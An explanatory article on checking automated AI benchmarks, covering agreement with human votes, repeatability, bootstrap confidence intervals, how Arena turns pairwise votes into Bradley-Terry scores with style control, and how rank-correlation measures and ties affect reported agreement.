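# Human Preference Agreement and Repeatability as Checks on Automated AI Benchmarks

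## What are the two checks, and why does a benchmark need them?

An automated benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for AI models and a scoring method that needs no person to judge each answer. Each task, question or prompt in the set is an item, and a run is one complete pass of a model through the items, including scoring. Developers use benchmark scores to decide whether a change improved a model, and other people use them to choose between models. Much of the appeal is the low price. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced Arena-Hard-Auto, a 500-prompt benchmark that tests a model for about $20.

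People don't read most of the answers behind an automated benchmark's score, so benchmark makers usually check the results in two ways. To check human preference agreement, they compare the benchmark's ranking of models with a ranking built from people's votes. To check repeatability, they run the same test again and see how much the scores change.

### Three ways to score without a person

The simplest scorer is software that compares the model's answer with an answer key or runs the model's code against a set of tests. The same answer always gets the same score, but the method only works for items with a checkable answer. A model can also solve a problem and still lose the mark because it wrote the result in a format the program could not read. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), which brings together nine countries and the European Union,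 warns in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* that automating evaluation creates pressure to test abilities that a machine can readily score, at the expense of the ability that evaluators set out to measure.

Open-ended items, such as a request to explain a contract clause to a tenant, have no single correct answer. Many benchmarks use an LLM judge for these, a language model that grades answers or picks the better of two. In Arena-Hard-Auto, the judge sees the tested model's answer alongside one from a fixed baseline model. It first generates its own solution, then rates its preference between the two answers on a five-point scale. Because judges can favour whichever answer comes first, Li and colleagues have it rate every pair once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

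A reward model is trained on human choices to give an answer a score that predicts what people would prefer. Reward models are a cheap substitute for human voters, but their quality varies considerably. *DualEval* (2026) tested two of them on pairs of answers for which a person had picked a clear winner, with 120 to 376 pairs in each subject area. Guessing would match the person's choice 50% of the time. A proprietary model picked the same winner in 72% to 88% of pairs, depending on the area. A public one did so in 71% of mathematics pairs but only 57% of coding pairs. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences*, a 2026 paper that also relies on reward models, acknowledges that they may not capture how much people's preferences differ.

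### Why a ranking needs checking

Suppose a benchmark has 500 open-ended items, and its LLM judge accepts 72% of model X's answers and 70% of model Y's, so the benchmark ranks X above Y. X may be the better model, but it may also have had a lucky run, or the 500 items may happen to suit it. Or the judge may favor long answers, and X writes long ones. Li and colleagues treat answer length as a possible source of bias in LLM judges, along with a judge's preference for its own output. The scores alone don't show which of these explanations applies.

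On its own, a small gap in benchmark scores can give readers very little basis for judging which output people would prefer. *AutoDesign* (2026) scored posters made by AI design systems and then had eleven volunteers compare the posters without knowing which system had made them. When two posters' scores were within 3 points of each other, the volunteers preferred the higher-scoring one 51.9% of the time, which is close to chance. When the gap was 20 points or more, they preferred it 74.4% of the time. These figures compare individual posters, so they do not carry over directly to rankings of whole systems. They also do not show whether small gaps predicted so little because the scores were noisy or because posters with similar scores were about equally good.

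### Validity and reliability

Educational and psychological testing has dealt with this problem for much longer than AI has, and it separates two properties of a score. The first, validity, is the degree to which evidence and theory support a particular interpretation of the score for a particular use. Because validity depends on the interpretation, the same benchmark can be a valid measure of which model office workers will like and a poor measure of which model reasons best. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to AI as construct validity, which is how far a benchmark score is evidence for a claim about what the benchmark is supposed to measure.

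Lee and Harris (2025), in *Reliability in Educational Measurement*, define reliability broadly as the extent to which scores stay consistent over replications of a measurement procedure. Someone has to decide what may change from one replication to the next (the items, the graders, the day of the test), and Lee and Harris hold that no choice is correct for every purpose. A choice that doesn't fit the purpose can make a test look more reliable than it is. In their example, an investigator wants to know whether candidates would keep their rank order on different questions and on a different day, but calculates a reliability coefficient from one sitting. That coefficient leaves out day-to-day variation, so it is probably too high.

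Bias shows the difference between validity and reliability most clearly. An error that pushes scores the same way every time can lower validity without lowering reliability. For example, an LLM judge that always favours long answers will repeat that bias each time the benchmark is run. Similarly, a benchmark that ranked models alphabetically would be perfectly repeatable, even though the order has nothing to do with their quality.

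GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school mathematics problems, is a less absurd case. Its makers compared models over multiple runs and reported standard deviations, which is good practice. Yet models did significantly worse on a new set of similar questions. Bean and colleagues note that this was probably because the original problems, or close relatives, had leaked into training data. More runs on the old problems would not have exposed the leak.

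### Repeatability and reproducibility

The second check needs a stricter term than "reliable", which doesn't specify what stays fixed. The Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM) defines two such terms in its international vocabulary of metrology, the science of measurement. Under a *repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, measuring system, operating conditions and location stay the same, and the measurements are repeated within a short time. *Measurement repeatability* is precision under those conditions, meaning how closely the repeated results agree.

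JCGM's *measurement reproducibility* is precision under looser conditions, which include different locations, operators and measuring systems. According to a note, a specification should list what changed and what did not, as far as is practical. Both terms seem likely to last, since ISO's *International vocabulary of metrology (VIM)* (2026), a draft new edition that went to a vote between April and July 2026, keeps them.

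A repeatability test of a benchmark runs the same items again soon after the first run, with the same prompts, settings, model version, provider and judge. A reproducibility test changes the team running the benchmark, the model's provider or the test software.

Results can vary even under the stricter condition. A language model normally picks its words partly at random, and setting its "temperature" (the control for that randomness) to zero does not remove all variation. The International Network attributes some of the remaining variation to the way providers process requests in batches. It also warns that different providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A repeatability test would miss this failure of reproducibility.

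### Confidence intervals and the bootstrap

To judge whether a 2-point gap is large, an evaluator needs to estimate how much scores vary by chance. The usual estimate is a 95% confidence interval, a range around the score calculated by a method that would capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions with fresh samples. In the example above, the standard formula for a percentage gives X a range of about 68% to 76% and Y a range of about 66% to 74%. The ranges overlap heavily, so the benchmark offers only weak evidence that X is better. If the models had been tested on separate groups of items, each group would need roughly 4,000 items to distinguish a 2-point gap from chance. Because both models answered the same items, an item-by-item comparison can often detect the gap with fewer items, but it requires item-level results, which leaderboards seldom show.

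Many benchmark scores are more complicated than a percentage, and no simple formula gives their confidence intervals. For these scores, evaluators use the bootstrap, which simulates new samples by reusing the existing data. If a benchmark has 500 items, a computer draws one at random 500 times, putting it back each time, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It calculates the score on this new set, then repeats the process hundreds or thousands of times. The range containing the middle 95% of these scores is the 95% confidence interval.

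*AmbiHTMLBench* (2026), a benchmark for converting document pages to HTML, did this 2,000 times, refitting its Bradley-Terry model each time. This statistical model turns pairwise wins and losses into one strength score per competitor. Li and colleagues used 100 rounds, which is quicker, but the ends of the interval then depend on only a handful of extreme rounds.

The kind of chance variation an interval covers depends on what is resampled. *AmbiHTMLBench* resampled whole pages, keeping all the comparisons on a page together, because an unusual page could skew all of them at once. *WorldBench* (2026) resampled individual comparisons in a survey of how visually varied people found several benchmarks. *AutoDesign* resampled both papers and reviewers. Its leading system had a 64.0% chance of beating a randomly chosen rival, with an interval from 55.2% to 77.8%. The interval is wide, as expected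 with only eleven reviewers.

The bootstrap also reuses stored results without running the model again, so its interval doesn't reflect a change that shifts every item's score together, such as a new version of the judge.

A benchmark score can estimate a model's accuracy on the exact questions in the benchmark or on the wider population of similar questions. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (2026), from the US standards institute NIST, separates the two. Estimates for the wider population have wider intervals because the choice of questions is itself a source of chance. Using data from 22 models on three benchmarks, NIST found that some pairs of models may differ significantly on the fixed questions but not on the wider population.

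A team that tests repeatability by rerunning the same 500 items many times can learn very precisely how X and Y compare on those items. It still may not know which would win on the next 500, which is what most leaderboard readers care about.

### What each check is for

The agreement check tests whether people would rank the models in the same order as the benchmark does. The benchmark's makers take a group of models that both the benchmark and human voters have ranked, and compare the two orders. The human ranking, or reference ranking, most often comes from Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena and LMArena), a public voting platform where people choose between the answers of two anonymous models. A typical recent case is *DR-Arena* (2026), an automated benchmark for AI agents that do research on the web. It reports a rank correlation of 0.94 with a human ranking, where 1 would mean an identical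 order, though based on only six models. The paper presents this as a test of the benchmark's "reliability", but in measurement theory it is evidence about validity, and only for the interpretation that the scores reflect what voters like.

The repeatability check tests whether the benchmark would rank the models the same way if it were run again. It requires no human data, only the time and money for more runs. A good result rules out a lucky run as the explanation for X's lead, but the judge's bias toward long answers could still explain it.

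Benchmark makers do not always report repeatability directly. Li and colleagues say that a benchmark meant to approximate human preference should agree with that preference and separate models with high confidence. Separation depends on noise, as repeatability does, but also on how much the models differ in strength. A noisy benchmark can therefore still tell a very strong model from a very weak one. Two nearly identical versions of the same model may be impossible to separate even when the benchmark gives steady results.

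Official guidance now recommends something close to both checks. The International Network advises evaluators to validate automated scoring against human judgments on a representative sample, run several trials per item and report uncertainty. Its human check is stricter than the usual one in one respect, because it applies to the scoring of individual answers. A benchmark can score many answers wrongly and still rank the models in roughly the right order. But when NIST introduced its own draft guidance in January 2026, in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, it wrote that consistent practices for validity and reproducibility "are only beginning to emerge".

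### How often benchmark makers do this

The best evidence on practice is the review by Bean and colleagues. They began with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, nearly all from 2020 to 2024. A keyword search cut these to 2,189, and a language model screened out most of those. Then 29 experts read the remaining papers, kept 445 that introduced or substantially changed a benchmark, and answered a fixed list of questions about each.

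Only 16.0% of the benchmarks reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. In their summary of the review, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) conclude that many reported "wins" could be due to chance. This is a fair warning, but the review counted what papers reported and did not recalculate their results, so it does not estimate how many wins would disappear under a proper test.

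The papers did somewhat better on validity. Of the 445 papers, 53.4% offered some evidence that the benchmark measures what it should, though even an argument that the design captures what users want could count. Fewer compared the benchmark with others of its kind (35.2%) or compared the models with how well people do on the same tasks (32.4%). The review did not count how many benchmarks had been compared with human preference votes. That comparison would have made little sense for many of them, since 40.7% scored answers by exact matching alone. LLM judges did at least part of the scoring in 17.1%.

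These percentages are approximate. One expert coded each paper, and when a second expert recoded 46 of them, the two agreed only moderately (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Even so, coding errors could not plausibly turn 16% into a majority. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release outside conferences.

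## How do human votes become a ranking of models?

Each vote on Arena records only which of two answers someone liked better. Arena uses a statistical model to turn millions of these votes into one score for each AI model.

### From a prompt to a vote

In what Arena calls a battle, a visitor types any prompt and two unnamed models answer it side by side. The visitor picks the better answer, presses "tie" or "both are bad", or keeps chatting with both models until ready to decide. Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) say in *Chatbot Arena* that they ask for comparisons because it is hard to hold many different users to one grading standard. The models' names appear after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes from people who already know the names don't count toward the ranking.

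Arena throws out some votes before it calculates rankings. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), in July 2025 a limit on heavily repeated prompts removed about 10% of votes, and a filter for users who tried to make a model reveal its identity removed less than 4%. Since September 2025 Arena has also dropped votes from users with statistically anomalous voting patterns.

In May 2026, Arena began counting votes from battles that start as ordinary one-model chats. It turns 10% of these chats into battles between two randomly chosen models. These battles produce no ties, because Arena discards them when the user skips the vote. Their prompts tend to be longer and harder, with more coding. A ranking from late 2026 therefore reflects a somewhat different mix of prompts than the reference ranking for a 2024 benchmark.

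### Why win rates mislead

The simplest ranking, by share of battles won, would be unfair because models face different opponents. Arena's policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), allows it to show new and leading models more often. Chiang and colleagues also favoured pairs of similar strength, because close contests take more votes to settle. Retired models are never compared with models added after they were retired.

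In the invented example below, model Q does better than model P against both opponents. P still has the higher overall win rate because most of its battles were against the weaker opponent.

| | Wins against a weak opponent | Wins against a strong opponent | All wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model P | 51 of 80 (64%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 58 of 100 |
| Model Q | 14 of 20 (70%) | 34 of 80 (43%) | 48 of 100 |

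A sound method has to estimate the strengths of P, Q, and their opponents at the same time. With these numbers, the Bradley-Terry model that Arena now uses puts Q about 50 points ahead of P.

### From Elo to Bradley-Terry

LMSYS, the research group that started Arena, first used Elo, the rating system best known from chess. The launch post, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023), ranked nine models this way from 4,700 votes. Elo changes both competitors' ratings after every battle:

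new rating = old rating + K × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie. The expected result depends on the gap between the two ratings before the battle, so a win over a strong opponent earns more points than a win over a weak one. K sets how far a single battle can move a rating.

But the order of the battles affects the ratings. Suppose two models both start at 1,000, with K set to 32, and each beats the other once. The model that wins first rises to 1,016. Because it is then the slight favourite, it loses 17.5 points in the second battle and ends at 998.5, while its rival ends at 1,001.5. The later winner ranks higher even though the two models have identical records.

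Updating ratings one game at a time is useful in chess, because players improve and recent games better reflect their current strength. According to LMSYS's December update, *Chatbot Arena* (2023), this is unnecessary for AI models because most of them don't change between battles and Arena has the whole history of battles in one place.

Before switching to Bradley-Terry, LMSYS tried to steady the Elo ratings by adjusting K and then by recalculating them over 1,000 random reshufflings of the battles. The reshuffling gave stable scores, but the confidence intervals were too wide. The switch to Bradley-Terry mainly improved the estimate of uncertainty, while the average scores stayed very similar and the ranking hardly changed.

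### The Bradley-Terry formula

The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength, s. The chance that model i beats model j depends only on the difference between their strengths:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(sᵢ − sⱼ))

This is the logistic function. Equal strengths give a 50% chance, and the chance approaches 100% as i's lead grows. The difference sᵢ − sⱼ equals the log-odds of i winning, which is the natural logarithm of the ratio of i's chance of winning to its chance of losing.

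Nobody observes the strengths directly, so Arena looks for the set of strengths that makes the recorded votes most probable. For each battle, let p be the formula's chance that the first model wins, and let h be 1 if it did win and 0 if it lost. The computer then maximises the log-likelihood, the sum over all battles of

h × log(p) + (1 − h) × log(1 − p)

Confident wrong predictions lower this sum much more than uncertain ones. When every battle has equal weight, the strengths that maximize the sum make each model's expected number of wins equal to its actual number. The order of the battles doesn't affect the sum. Neither does adding the same amount to every strength, so Chiang and colleagues fix one model's strength at zero and measure the others relative to it.

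The formula has no outcome for a tie, so LMSYS counted each tie as half a win and half a loss, which amounts to setting h to 0.5. A model with 60 wins and 40 losses against an opponent therefore gets the same score as one with 40 wins, 20 losses and 40 ties, although voters had no preference in many of the second model's battles. When voters can declare a tie, a "win rate" calculated from Arena scores includes those half-wins.

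### What a point is worth

Arena reports strengths on the chess scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of 10 to 1. One unit of log-odds is then 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about 174 points.

A model that wins 60 of 100 battles has odds of 60 to 40, or 1.5. The natural logarithm of 1.5 is 0.405, and multiplying that by 174 gives a lead of about 70 points. A model with a 10-point lead should win only about 51.4% of battles, and one with a 100-point lead should win about 64%.

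Arena's documentation of this scale is slightly confusing. In *Statistical Extensions of the Bradley-Terry and Elo Models*, Angelopoulos, Chiang and Patil say that Arena normally multiplies the fitted coefficients by 400 and adds 1,000, a step they call "purely cosmetic". If those coefficients were ordinary natural-log strengths, a 60% win rate would correspond to a 162-point lead instead of 70. But the launch post specifies a base-10 logistic curve, which gives 70 points.

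Published confidence intervals also fit the base-10 scale. In a small Arena category that the website AITNT (2026) reproduced, a model with about 1,000 votes has an interval of ±19 points. On the base-10 scale, 1,000 evenly matched battles without ties should give about ±22 points, and ties narrow the interval slightly. The other reading of the formula would give about ±50 points.

### What the model assumes

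The Bradley-Terry model assumes that each AI model has a single, fixed strength, but companies can change a model without changing its name, so LMSYS tries to use specific, dated versions. When it separated two versions of GPT-4 that it had earlier pooled, the March 2023 version scored 1,201 and the June version 1,152. LMSYS could not tell whether the gap meant that users preferred the older version, because Arena's visitors might have changed in the meantime, or the comparison might have been unfair because the older version had not faced the newest models.

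A single strength also can't show that a model is excellent at coding but mediocre at poetry, because it averages over whatever Arena's visitors happen to ask. Arena's separate rankings by subject help, though each is based on fewer votes.

The model also assumes a strict form of transitivity. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, A must beat C about 69% of the time, because the log-odds add. Real preferences could be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, each 60% of the time. Given equal numbers of battles for each pair, the model would score all three the same and predict 50% for every pair. At launch, LMSYS found that predicted and actual win rates matched "relatively well", though with only nine models and 4,700 votes, this was not a demanding test.

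Finally, the calculation treats votes as independent and comparable. A hundred votes from one person count as much as one vote each from a hundred people, although they are weaker evidence of what people in general prefer. Careless or dishonest votes also violate this assumption.

If the assumptions fail, the calculation still produces scores, and Chiang and colleagues point out that, with enough votes, a suitable method can still give valid confidence intervals. But these intervals describe only the best-fitting score, which may still be a poor summary of the model. The fit also depends on which pairs supply most of the votes. Arena gives less weight to battles between frequently shown pairs so that they don't dominate. This widens the intervals, as Arena noted when it changed its weighting in July 2025.

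### Intervals and rank spreads

Until that same month, according to the changelog, Arena calculated its confidence intervals with the bootstrap. It now uses a formula that gives nearly the same intervals with much less computation. Chiang and colleagues had recommended this kind of formula, called the "sandwich" estimator, in 2024. It combines how sharply the likelihood falls from its maximum with how much the votes scatter around the predictions.

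Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many votes. In the category that AITNT reproduced, the interval was ±40 points at 231 votes, ±24 at 660 and ±17 at about 1,300. Arena requires at least 1,000 votes before it lists a model, and usually collects more.

Arena also uses the intervals to compute a rank spread, the range of places a model might plausibly hold. A model's best possible rank is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above its own. Its worst possible rank is one plus the number of other models whose interval extends above the lower end of its own.

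LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, which announced the public release of the ranking code, includes an example with real votes. An early version of Gemini 2.5 Pro came second, with an interval from 1,082.0 to 1,113.8. Only the final version of Gemini 2.5 Pro had an interval entirely above that range, so the early version's best possible rank is 2. Five of the other nine models in the top ten had intervals reaching above 1,082.0, so its worst possible rank is at least 6.

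Arena calls two models tied if their rank spreads overlap, which can happen even when their confidence intervals do not. In the same example, DeepSeek-R1's interval ran from 1,067.2 to 1,081.8, just below the early Gemini's. Its best possible rank was 3, so the two rank spreads overlap and the models count as tied.

### Adjusting for length and formatting

A model can win votes with long, attractively formatted answers as well as with correct ones. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a correction called style control, which adds the style of the two answers to the Bradley-Terry formula:

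log-odds that i beats j = (sᵢ − sⱼ) + style coefficients × style differences

The style differences cover length in tokens (the word pieces that models read and write) and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. LMSYS divides each difference by the two answers' total, so 20 tokens against 40 counts as a big difference and 500 against 520 as a small one. It then puts the differences on a common scale and estimates the style coefficients and the models' strengths together. With style control, the gap between two models' scores predicts how often one would beat the other if their answers had the same length and formatting.

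Length had by far the largest coefficient, at 0.249, while those for lists, headers and bold text were between 0.019 and 0.031. One unit of the rescaled length difference was therefore equivalent to about 43 points of model strength. After the correction, Grok-2-mini fell from 6th place to 18th and GPT-4o-mini from 6th to 11th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th.

Formatting may have mattered despite its small coefficients. Claude 3 Opus rose to 8th when LMSYS corrected for formatting alone, but only to 14th when it corrected for length alone. The formatting coefficients were larger when length was left out, which suggests that the two tend to go together and their effects are hard to separate.

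The correction can also remove credit that a model deserves. A mathematics answer that shows its working is longer, and it may also be better. LMSYS acknowledges that its observational analysis cannot rule this out, and has proposed randomised trials to measure the effects properly. Until someone runs such trials, comparing the two rankings shows how much the order depends on style, but not which order is right.

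Arena has since used the same method to correct for other influences on votes. LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added corrections for emoji and emotional tone, which lowered the ranks of Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick. In battles that begin as ordinary chats, Arena corrects for an advantage to the answer on the left and to models from the same company as the model that answered earlier in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes a competing human-vote leaderboard that also corrects for loading time.

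Even Arena makes these choices differently for different rankings. In August 2025 it made the plain Bradley-Terry scores the default for its search ranking, because style seemed to affect votes differently there. A benchmark maker who reports agreement with Arena therefore needs to specify the ranking, its date and the corrections applied to it.

### How close the top models are

On November 22, 2026, the main text ranking from Arena (2026) covered 427 models and 9,241,799 votes. The last column below shows the formula's results for the published scores.

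| Rank | Model and setting | Score | Battles the leader should win against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1,527 | – |
| 2 | Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 1,520 | 51.0% |
| 3 | Gemini 4 Neon (xHigh) | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 4 | Muse Wonder (Max) | 1,512 | 52.2% |
| 5 | Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 1,507 | 52.9% |
| 6 | Claude Fable 5 (High) | 1,504 | 53.3% |
| 7 | Claude Opus 4.6 (High) | 1,503 | 53.4% |
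| 8 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| 9 | Claude Fable 5.1 (Max) | 1,502 | 53.6% |
| 10 | Claude Opus 4.7 (High) | 1,501 | 53.7% |

The leader should win only about 55% of battles even against the model in 15th place, which has 1,493 points. The overview lists no confidence intervals or vote counts for individual models, but judging from the intervals in AITNT's copy, two models would each need roughly 14,000 votes for a 7-point gap between them to exceed its margin of error. A model that has been on Arena for months could realistically have that many, but a newly listed one may have little more than 1,000.

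The scores also move a little from day to day. Four days earlier, Arena (2026) listed Carbon at 1,526 and Argon at 1,521. Carbon's lead then grew from 5 points to 7 as about 50,000 votes came in across all models. Neon fell from 1,518 to 1,512, but its listed setting also changed from High to xHigh, so the two scores may not describe the same system.

In software, Arena (2026) ranked Carbon first with 1,549 points, one point ahead of the next model. A one-point lead means winning about 50.1% of battles. By the same rough estimate, confirming that lead would take some 700,000 votes for each model, but the whole category had only 3.1 million votes, spread over 427 models. The votes are therefore almost no evidence against a benchmark that reverses the top two. Larger gaps are much more informative. Granite 4.1 8B, a small model with 1,305 points on the main ranking, should lose to Carbon about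 78% of the time, so a benchmark that put it ahead would clearly contradict the voters.

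## How is agreement between two rankings calculated?

A benchmark maker can score a group of models, look up the same models on Arena, and measure how well the two lists match. Three correlation coefficients and one simple percentage are commonly used for this. They can give quite different results for the same lists, so "0.9 agreement" means little unless the reader knows which measure was used.

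### Four measures, one example

In this invented example, the benchmark puts the top two of five models in the wrong order and gets everything else right.

| Model | Arena score | Benchmark score | Arena rank | Benchmark rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 78 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 1,490 | 80 | 2 | 1 |
| C | 1,450 | 70 | 3 | 3 |
| D | 1,400 | 58 | 4 | 4 |
| E | 1,310 | 39 | 5 | 5 |

Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves. If x is a model's Arena score, y is its benchmark score, and x̄ and ȳ are the averages over all the models, then

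r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² × Σ(y − ȳ)²]

The result is 1 when the scores lie on a rising straight line, −1 when they lie on a falling one, and 0 when they have no straight-line relationship. Here it is 0.996. A and B have almost the same score as each other on both lists, so swapping them barely lowers the result.

Spearman correlation applies the same formula to the ranks. Without ties, it simplifies to

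ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / [n(n² − 1)]

where d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models. A and B are each off by one place, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/120, or 0.9.

Kendall correlation counts pairs of models. Five models make 10 pairs. A pair is concordant if both lists put the same model ahead and discordant if they don't. With C concordant and D discordant pairs,

τ = (C − D) / (C + D)

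which is (9 − 1)/10, or 0.8. Pairwise accuracy is the share of concordant pairs, C / (C + D), or 90%.

Without ties, Kendall's tau and pairwise accuracy contain the same information. *Improving Statistical Significance in Human Evaluation of Automatic Metrics* (Thompson, Mathur and colleagues, 2024) gives the short proof. Every pair is either concordant or discordant, so tau equals twice the pairwise accuracy minus one. A tau of 0.8 is therefore the same result as 90% accuracy, on a scale where coin-flipping scores 0 instead of 50%.

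Suppose the benchmark instead gets the top two right and swaps D and E. Spearman is still 0.9, Kendall 0.8 and pairwise accuracy 90%, although most people choosing a model care far more about the top of the list. Pearson falls to 0.67 because the swap reverses a large gap of 90 Arena points.

Spearman and Kendall diverge when a model lands far from its correct rank. Suppose one benchmark puts A last and keeps the other four models in order, while another reverses the top three and swaps the bottom two. Both get 6 of 10 pairs right, so their Kendall scores are equal, but Spearman is 0 for the first and 0.5 for the second. Spearman squares each rank difference d, so one large misplacement lowers the score more than several small ones.

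When few models are ranked, the Spearman correlation can take only a few values. For six models, one swap of neighbours gives 0.943, and the next lower value is 0.886. *DR-Arena* reported 0.94 for its six models, so if there were no ties, its ranking differed from the human one by one swap of neighbours.

Machine translation researchers have switched between these measures several times. They test a "metric", a program that scores translations, against human ratings, much as benchmark makers test a benchmark against votes. According to Thompson and colleagues' history of the yearly competition at the WMT conference, the organisers used Spearman from 2007 to 2013. They then moved to Pearson, partly because Spearman penalises a wrong order equally whether two systems are close or far apart. In 2021 they adopted pairwise accuracy, partly because a few outlying systems had distorted Pearson.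 Like Spearman, pairwise accuracy ignores the size of the differences between systems.

### Agreement on models and agreement on single answers

All of these figures compare whole models. Researchers also measure agreement on single answers by showing a judge two answers that a person has already voted on and counting how often the judge picks the same one. This is pairwise accuracy too, so a reader has to check whether the pairs are models or answers.

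A judge can match a voter by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The correction can be large. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro made the same choice as people on 84.9% of answer pairs from MT-Bench, an older benchmark of open-ended questions, but its kappa was only 0.51. Part of that gap probably comes from ties, which the 84.9% figure excludes.

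A judge can often disagree with people about individual battles and still rank models correctly, because random mistakes cancel out. Suppose people prefer model X to model Y in 60% of battles, and a judge reverses 35% of their choices at random. X then wins 0.60 × 0.65 + 0.40 × 0.35, or 53%, of the judge's verdicts. X's margin over an even split shrinks from 10 points to 3, so the benchmark needs about 11 times as many verdicts to detect it. X is still ahead, though, so with enough items the judge would rank every pair of models correctly while agreeing with people on only 65% of battles.

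Mistakes that all favour the same model don't cancel out. If a judge agrees with people on 88% of the same battles but makes all its mistakes in Y's favour, X's win rate falls from 60% to 48% and Y comes out ahead. Adding more items would only make the wrong order look more certain.

Frick, Li and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement on the same data in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024). Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations, includes 16,038 Arena votes on answers from 20 models. They had LLM judges and reward models choose between the same answers, then ranked the 20 models separately from each judge's or reward model's choices. The last column of the table below converts their Kendall figures into counts of model pairs, assuming no ties.

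| Judge | Instructions taken from | Answers: same choice as the voter | Models: Spearman | Model pairs in the voters' order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.7% | 0.962 | 177 of 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Arena-Hard-Auto | 67.3% | 0.967 | 179 of 190 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Arena-Hard-Auto | 65.7% | 0.970 | 181 of 190 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | AlpacaEval | 65.3% | 0.853 | 163 of 190 |

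The bottom two judges differ by less than half a point in accuracy on answers, but one puts 9 pairs of models in the wrong order and the other 27. The most accurate entry, a panel of several judges, matched only 68.6% of votes. No judge could match every vote, because two people shown the same answers often disagree.

*Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (Han and Kim, 2026), the newest comparison, is less reassuring about rankings. It had five recent models judge 4,000 Arena battles between nine older ones. Han and Kim preregistered a prediction that agreement would be low on answers but high on models, with a median Kendall above 0.8. Agreement on answers was low, with kappas from 0.05 to 0.30. These kappas slightly understate agreement, because the sample had no tied votes and every tie from a judge counted as a disagreement. But the median Kendall was only 0.67, and the judges varied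 widely. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite put 34 of the 36 model pairs in the voters' order, while GPT-6 Luna managed 21, slightly more than the 18 expected by chance.

Luna's mistakes were partly systematic. On a scale from 0 to 1, it scored Anthropic's models 0.245 higher than the voters did when those models faced another company's model. Han and Kim ran Luna with its reasoning turned off, so they cannot tell whether that setting or the model itself caused the bias. They also found that the rankings alone could not have revealed the bias, because with only nine models, random mistakes at the same rate could have produced all five Kendall figures.

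Judges can also agree more closely on rankings than on single items. In *ComplexIF* (2026), a test of how well models follow instructions, three judges ranked 14 models almost identically, with Spearman correlations of 0.97 to 0.98, but agreed only moderately on single items. Their agreement is not evidence about human preference, because the judges may share biases.

Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, tested whether a benchmark maker can choose a judge by its accuracy on single answers. They ranked 12 candidate judges on one set of human-rated answers, both by how often each judge picked the answer people preferred and by how closely the resulting ranking of models matched the human one. The two orders of judges differed substantially. Orders based on the second measure were much more alike, even when they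 came from different data. A benchmark maker should therefore test a judge on the ranking it is meant to produce.

For training a model, agreement on individual answers can matter more than agreement on rankings. Frick and colleagues used nine reward models to train nine copies of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, then collected 12,190 votes on the trained models through Arena. Among the measures based on human preference, a reward model's accuracy on single answers best predicted how much people liked the model trained with it. Spearman and Kendall correlations had almost no predictive value. This makes sense because each reward model was used in training to choose among answers from one model, and never to compare different models.

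This evidence covers only nine reward models and one training method, direct preference optimization, which learns from a fixed set of preferred and rejected answers. *RewardBench 2* (2025) tested another method, in which the model keeps writing new answers for the reward model to score. With that method, reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good results.

### Ties

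Two models rarely tie exactly, because their scores are averages over hundreds of items, but single answers often do. *Ties Matter* (Deutsch, Foster and Freitag, 2023) found that experts gave both translations the same score in 53% of English–German pairs, usually because neither contained an error.

The simplest treatment is to drop the ties, as Frick and colleagues do when a voter chose "tie". But then a judge pays no penalty for seeing a clear winner where people saw none. Statisticians have also adapted Kendall. If T_h is the number of pairs tied only in the human scores and T_m the number tied only in the automatic scores, the most common variant is

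τ_b = (C − D) / √[(C + D + T_h)(C + D + T_m)]

This still gives no credit for correctly predicting a tie. Deutsch and colleagues illustrate the problem with six translations that people score 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 and 2. One metric scores them 0, 0, 0, 0, 2 and 1, which gets one of the 15 pairs wrong. Another scores them 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which breaks all six ties. The two metrics have nearly equal τ_b values, 0.78 and 0.77, and three variants that WMT had used give the second metric a perfect 1.

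Deutsch and colleagues' solution is a pairwise accuracy that counts shared ties as correct. If T_hm is the number of pairs tied in both sets of scores,

accuracy with ties = (C + T_hm) / (C + D + T_h + T_m + T_hm)

The two metrics then score 93% and 60%.

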